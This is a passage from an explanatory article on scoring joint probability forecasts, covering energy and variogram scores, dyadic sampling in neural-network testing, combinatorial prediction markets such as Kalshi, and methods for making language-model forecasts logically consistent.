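
Scoring the payoff tests only the decision the user had in mind. If the company later makes another decision that depends on the same races, it needs a new estimate with its own record. A joint estimate could serve both decisions.

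### The logarithmic score of a combination

In a joint estimate, the expert gives a probability to each possible combination of answers. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability the expert gave to the combination that occurred.

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compares a fair coin with one that is equally likely to always land heads or always land tails. For a single toss of either coin, the right estimate is a 50% chance of heads, which scores 0.69. For two tosses, the right joint estimate gives each of the four possible results 25% if the coin is fair, but for the other coin it gives 50% to two heads and 50% to two tails.

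Suppose the second coin lands heads twice. The fair-coin estimate scores −ln 0.25 = 1.39 and the other estimate scores −ln 0.5 = 0.69. After ten heads in a row, the scores are 6.93 and 0.69. If the coin is fair, the other estimate gets an infinitely bad score as soon as two tosses differ.

The joint score is also the sum of the scores for predictions made one after another:

−ln P(*y*₁, *y*₂) = −ln P(*y*₁) − ln P(*y*₂ given *y*₁).

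The second estimate scores 0.69 on the first toss and 0 on every later one, because the first toss determines the rest. The joint score therefore rewards an expert for drawing the right conclusions from earlier answers.

Joint scoring is also less misleading than separate scoring after a run of good years. Suppose a lender makes 100 loans a year, and 2% default in each of ten years without a recession. One expert gives every loan an independent 2% chance of default. Another gives the same estimate for normal years but allows for a 10% chance each year of a recession in which 32% of loans default, which raises each loan's overall chance to 5%. If we score the loans separately and add up the logarithmic scores, the first expert leads by 12.1, meaning their estimates made the results about 190,000 times as likely. The joint scores differ by only 1.05, a factor of 2.9, because the period counts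 as ten chances of a recession instead of 1,000 separate tests. A single recession year with 32 defaults would put the second expert ahead by about 60 on the joint score.

### Many combinations, few results

With *n* yes-or-no questions, there are 2ⁿ combinations of answers. Ten questions have 1,024 combinations, and 100 loans have about 10³⁰. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (2025) describes the same growth in forecasts for self-driving cars, where eight road users with six possible paths each have about 1.7 million combinations. The paper describes a method that adds one road user at a time and keeps only the most probable combinations at each step. But the method ranks combinations by multiplying the separate probabilities, so it ignores any dependence between road users.

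An expert can't list 10³⁰ probabilities, but a formula or simulation can produce them. For example, the estimate that allows for a recession needs only three numbers.

The shortage of results is harder to overcome. Sixteen Senate races provide sixteen individual scores but only one joint score, and the next joint score comes two years later. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) similarly argues that when people face only a few high-stakes decisions, such as how to treat breast cancer, calibration on those few is too big an assumption.

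A joint score also combines errors in the single probabilities with errors about dependence. To separate them, the user can score the expert's single probabilities again as if the questions were independent. In a year with two defaults among 100 loans, the estimate that allows for a recession scores 9.9, while the estimate that treats the loans as independent scores 11.0. Both give each loan a 5% chance of default, so the difference comes only from the assumption about dependence.

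### Energy and variogram scores

Weather forecasters and others often produce joint estimates by running a simulation many times. If no run matches what happens, the simulation has given the actual result a probability of zero, so its logarithmic score is infinite. Two other scores avoid this problem by measuring distances.

The energy score is the average distance between the simulated results and the actual one, minus half the average distance between two simulated results. The second part stops the score from penalising justified uncertainty. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) notes that this score is strictly proper.

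The variogram score uses pairs of quantities, such as the temperatures in two cities. For each pair, it raises the actual gap and each simulated gap to a chosen power, subtracts the average of the simulated values from the actual value, and squares the result. The score is the sum of these squares over all pairs.

The table shows how the two estimates score on two tosses of the coin that always lands the same way, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Lower scores are better.

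| Score | Fair-coin estimate | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, one toss | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Logarithmic, two tosses together | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Energy, two tosses together | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Variogram, two tosses together | 0.25 | 0 |

The energy score changes very little when the dependence is weaker. Suppose two coins land the same way 65% of the time. Assuming they are independent worsens the expected energy score by 1.6% and the expected variogram score by 10%. Pinson and Tastu criticised the energy score for this weakness in 2013, and *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) found the same pattern in its own tests.

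A small percentage change in a score doesn't always make errors harder to detect, because the score may also vary less by chance. In the example with two coins, either score would need about 160 repetitions for the better forecaster's lead to reach twice its standard deviation. But *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) compared four joint scores on financial data and found that the energy score was generally the worst at telling good models from bad ones, while the variogram score with a power of 0.5 did best in most settings.

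*Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (2026) compared two sets of forecasts with identical individual predictions, one with realistic correlations and one with none. The correlations improved the energy score by 2%, from 0.316 to 0.309, and the variogram score by 31%, from 0.090 to 0.061.

The variogram score, too, fails to detect some errors. If a forecaster predicts every temperature 5 degrees too high, the predicted differences between cities stay the same, so the score doesn't change. A user therefore needs to score the single estimates as well. The two scores also differ in how much computation they need. Doubling the number of simulations roughly quadruples the computation for the full energy score, while doubling the number of quantities quadruples it for the variogram score.

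### The Neural Testbed

In 2021, Osband and colleagues tested whether methods for training neural networks that do equally well on single predictions also do equally well on joint ones. They generated artificial yes-or-no problems whose true probabilities they knew, trained each method on some examples, and measured how much worse its expected logarithmic score was than that of the true probabilities. They did this for one prediction at a time and for ten together. These are four of the seven methods:

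| Method | Correct answers | Error, one prediction | Error, ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 79.3% | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble of networks | 79.2% | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Sampling many possible networks | 79.6% | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The two ensembles differ only in that each network in the second has a fixed random function added to its output. These "prior functions" make the networks' predictions differ where there is little data. They hardly affect the average prediction, but they help the ensemble represent which unknown answers depend on each other.

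The researchers then used the methods to choose repeatedly among 1,000 actions while learning which ones gave the highest rewards. Methods with smaller errors on ten predictions scored together lost much less over 50,000 choices, but errors on single predictions were not significantly related to the losses. The researchers left the sampling method out of this test because it needed far too much computing.

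### Dyadic sampling

The original Testbed used inputs with only two coordinates. With more coordinates, ten randomly chosen inputs are rarely similar enough for one answer to provide information about another. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with a bag of coins in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*. Each coin has its own unknown chance of heads, and every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After one toss lands heads, the right probability of heads on another toss of the same coin is 2/3, while for a different coin it is still 1/2.

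If the bag holds 1,000 coins and each of ten tosses uses a coin picked at random, there is a 4% chance that any coin is picked more than once, so the test would almost never catch an expert who says 1/2 every time. Tossing one coin ten times would catch that expert, but not one who wrongly thinks that all the coins have the same chance of heads.

Dyadic sampling, which picks two coins at random and randomly divides the ten tosses between them, can catch both mistakes. In the researchers' tests on a standard statistical model with five or more coordinates, ten inputs chosen by dyadic sampling clearly separated the best possible forecaster from one who always said 50%, while even 10,000 ordinary random inputs did not.

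They also applied it to ten real data sets, including images of handwritten digits and records of wine quality. After tuning, the methods again made single predictions about equally well but differed widely in how well they made joint ones. Their joint scores on artificial and real data had a correlation of 0.94.

Dyadic sampling is a shortcut, and the researchers warn that a method can do well on it and badly on the full joint estimate. Scoring every pair of questions is a simpler shortcut with the same weakness. Sixteen races have only 120 pairs, but the probabilities for pairs don't determine the probabilities for larger combinations. For example, if three fair coins always show an even number of heads, any two of them behave like independent coins, so scoring pairs can't detect the rule. But these three coins can never all show heads, while three independent coins would do so 12.5% of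 the time.

Drug developers have since used joint estimates to choose batches of molecules to test. If the molecules in a batch are too similar, they may all fail for the same reason. In *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) found that versions of their model that scored similarly on single predictions scored differently on joint predictions under dyadic sampling. In a simulated search among 46,000 molecules, the version with the best joint scores needed only a fifth as many rounds to match the best result of a simpler search.

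Researchers who predict how people move have found the same problem with single scores. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) warns that separate predictions can combine into movements that contradict the joint forecast, and that the usual accuracy measures don't detect this.

### Asking about dependence

Sometimes an expert can provide a joint estimate by answering a few questions about a common cause. A lender can ask for the chance of a recession, the default rate in a recession and the default rate otherwise. If the loans are independent once we know whether there is a recession, the answers determine the probability of every combination of defaults. The lender can score the estimated chance of a recession every year, but if recessions come once in ten years, it can score the estimated default rate in a recession only once a decade.

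If nobody knows the cause, the lender can ask how likely a second borrower is to default if the first does. The answer is 5% if the loans are independent and 21% if there is a 10% chance of a recession. The lender can score this estimate only if the first borrower defaults. For two loans, three estimates are enough: the chance that the first defaults, the chance that the second defaults if the first does, and the chance that the second defaults if the first doesn't. In general, *n* loans require 2ⁿ − 1 estimates.

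People can make serious mistakes when judging how likely combinations of events are. In an experiment Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983, participants read a description of a woman called Linda, and 85% rated it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right, because she is a bank teller in both cases. But asking people directly for a correlation can work reasonably well. In 2000, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler compared six ways of asking about dependence and found that this was the most accurate, ahead of working out the correlation from people's conditional or joint probabilities.

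A correlation describes only a pair, so even a correct one for every pair of loans does not settle the lender's risk of bankruptcy.

### Markets in combinations

A combinatorial prediction market lets people trade on combinations of events. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a version that pays each trader for improving the market's joint estimate, as measured by the logarithmic score. A trader can then profit from knowing that two events are related without having a view on how likely either one is.

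Kalshi, a US exchange for trading on events, lets customers create combinations of conditions. Nechepurenko (2026), in *On-Demand Combinatorial Event Markets on Kalshi*, counted 7.6 million new combinations in one week of August 2026, with an average of nearly nine conditions each. Only 35% showed any trading activity when he retrieved the data. The combinations drew on about 84,000 different conditions, but a few were used so often that the variety was equivalent to about 720 equally popular ones.

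Trading volume can also exaggerate how much information a market in combined bets contains. *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season* (Ramsey and Gouker, 2026) reports that combinations made up 61% of Kalshi's volume of nearly $5 billion on one September weekend. On a later $3 billion day, long-shot combinations made up 38% of the volume, but customers had staked only $4.1 million on them, according to *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (Tupikova, 2026).

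The prices of combinations are less reliable than those of single events. In *ParlayMarket*, Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) found that the gap between buying and selling prices averaged 11.9 cents for combinations on Kalshi and 5.1 cents for single events. Dealers quote a price for each combination separately, and some quotes imply that several events are more likely to all happen than one of them is to happen at all.

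Rana and colleagues propose an automated dealer that derives every price from one joint estimate and updates that estimate after each trade. It stores one number for each event and one for each pair, so sixteen events need 136 numbers instead of the 65,535 needed for a full joint distribution. All the prices are consistent with each other, but the dealer can learn only the best approximation based on pairs. Someone also has to fund its losses, which grow at most with the square of the number of events.

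Prices seldom contradict one another for long where traders can easily profit from the contradiction. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) examined 8.59 million pairs of prices on who would win a basketball game and by how much. It found only 290 episodes in which a trader could have profited from a contradiction, mostly in the last minutes of play.

### Making estimates fit together

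Language models have no traders to correct them, and their answers to separate questions often contradict each other. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second event can't be more likely than the first.

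The simplest way to remove the contradiction is projection, which changes the estimates as little as possible. Here it moves both to 45%. Whatever happens in the election, this lowers the sum of the two squared errors by at least 0.005. Andrews and Sarkar cite earlier work showing that projection can always improve incoherent forecasts on average.

But projection doesn't use any information about which estimate was wrong. If the right probabilities were 40% and 30%, the first estimate was already correct and projection made it wrong. The guarantee covers the total for both questions, so someone who needs only the first estimate may end up worse off.

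Yuan and colleagues developed a method that uses the forecaster's reasoning to decide which estimates to change. For each question, a language model writes related ones, such as the opposite question or a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. GPT-5.1 then searches the web and forecasts each question separately, with an explanation. A smaller model reads all the forecasts and explanations for the group and revises the forecasts. The researchers trained the smaller model to lower the Brier score and reduce contradictions without moving too far from the original forecasts.

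They tested it on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench. It lowered the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and reduced three measures of contradiction by 82% to 90%. The table compares it with other approaches and with versions of the method that lack one part:

| Approach | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions about totals | Change in contradictions about order |
|---|---|---|---|
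| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Asking GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Averaging ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Method without the explanations | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Method without the penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Method with ten forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |

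Projection removed every contradiction but improved accuracy only slightly. The researchers measured accuracy on the original questions alone, so the guarantee for the whole group of questions did not apply.

In the table, consistency also does not appear to be the main source of the new method's accuracy. The Brier score improved by about as much when either the penalty for contradictions or the related questions were removed, but most of the improvement disappeared when the explanations were removed. The full method removed far more contradictions than a plain average of ten forecasts did, but its lead in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. It requires about seven forecasts for each question, as well as the training.

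The method handles only logical relationships that someone has identified in advance. The researchers scored only single questions, so their results don't show whether the revised forecasts give better probabilities for combinations of events.

Consistent estimates can be badly wrong about such combinations. In the survey data that Wu and Xiao used, 52.1% of people had credit-card debt and 40.6% had car loans, so anywhere from 0 to 40.6% could have had both. Assuming independence gives 21.1%, closer to the true 28.0% than the simulation's 16.1%. Checking for contradictions could not have identified the right figure, which requires data on both debts from the same people.
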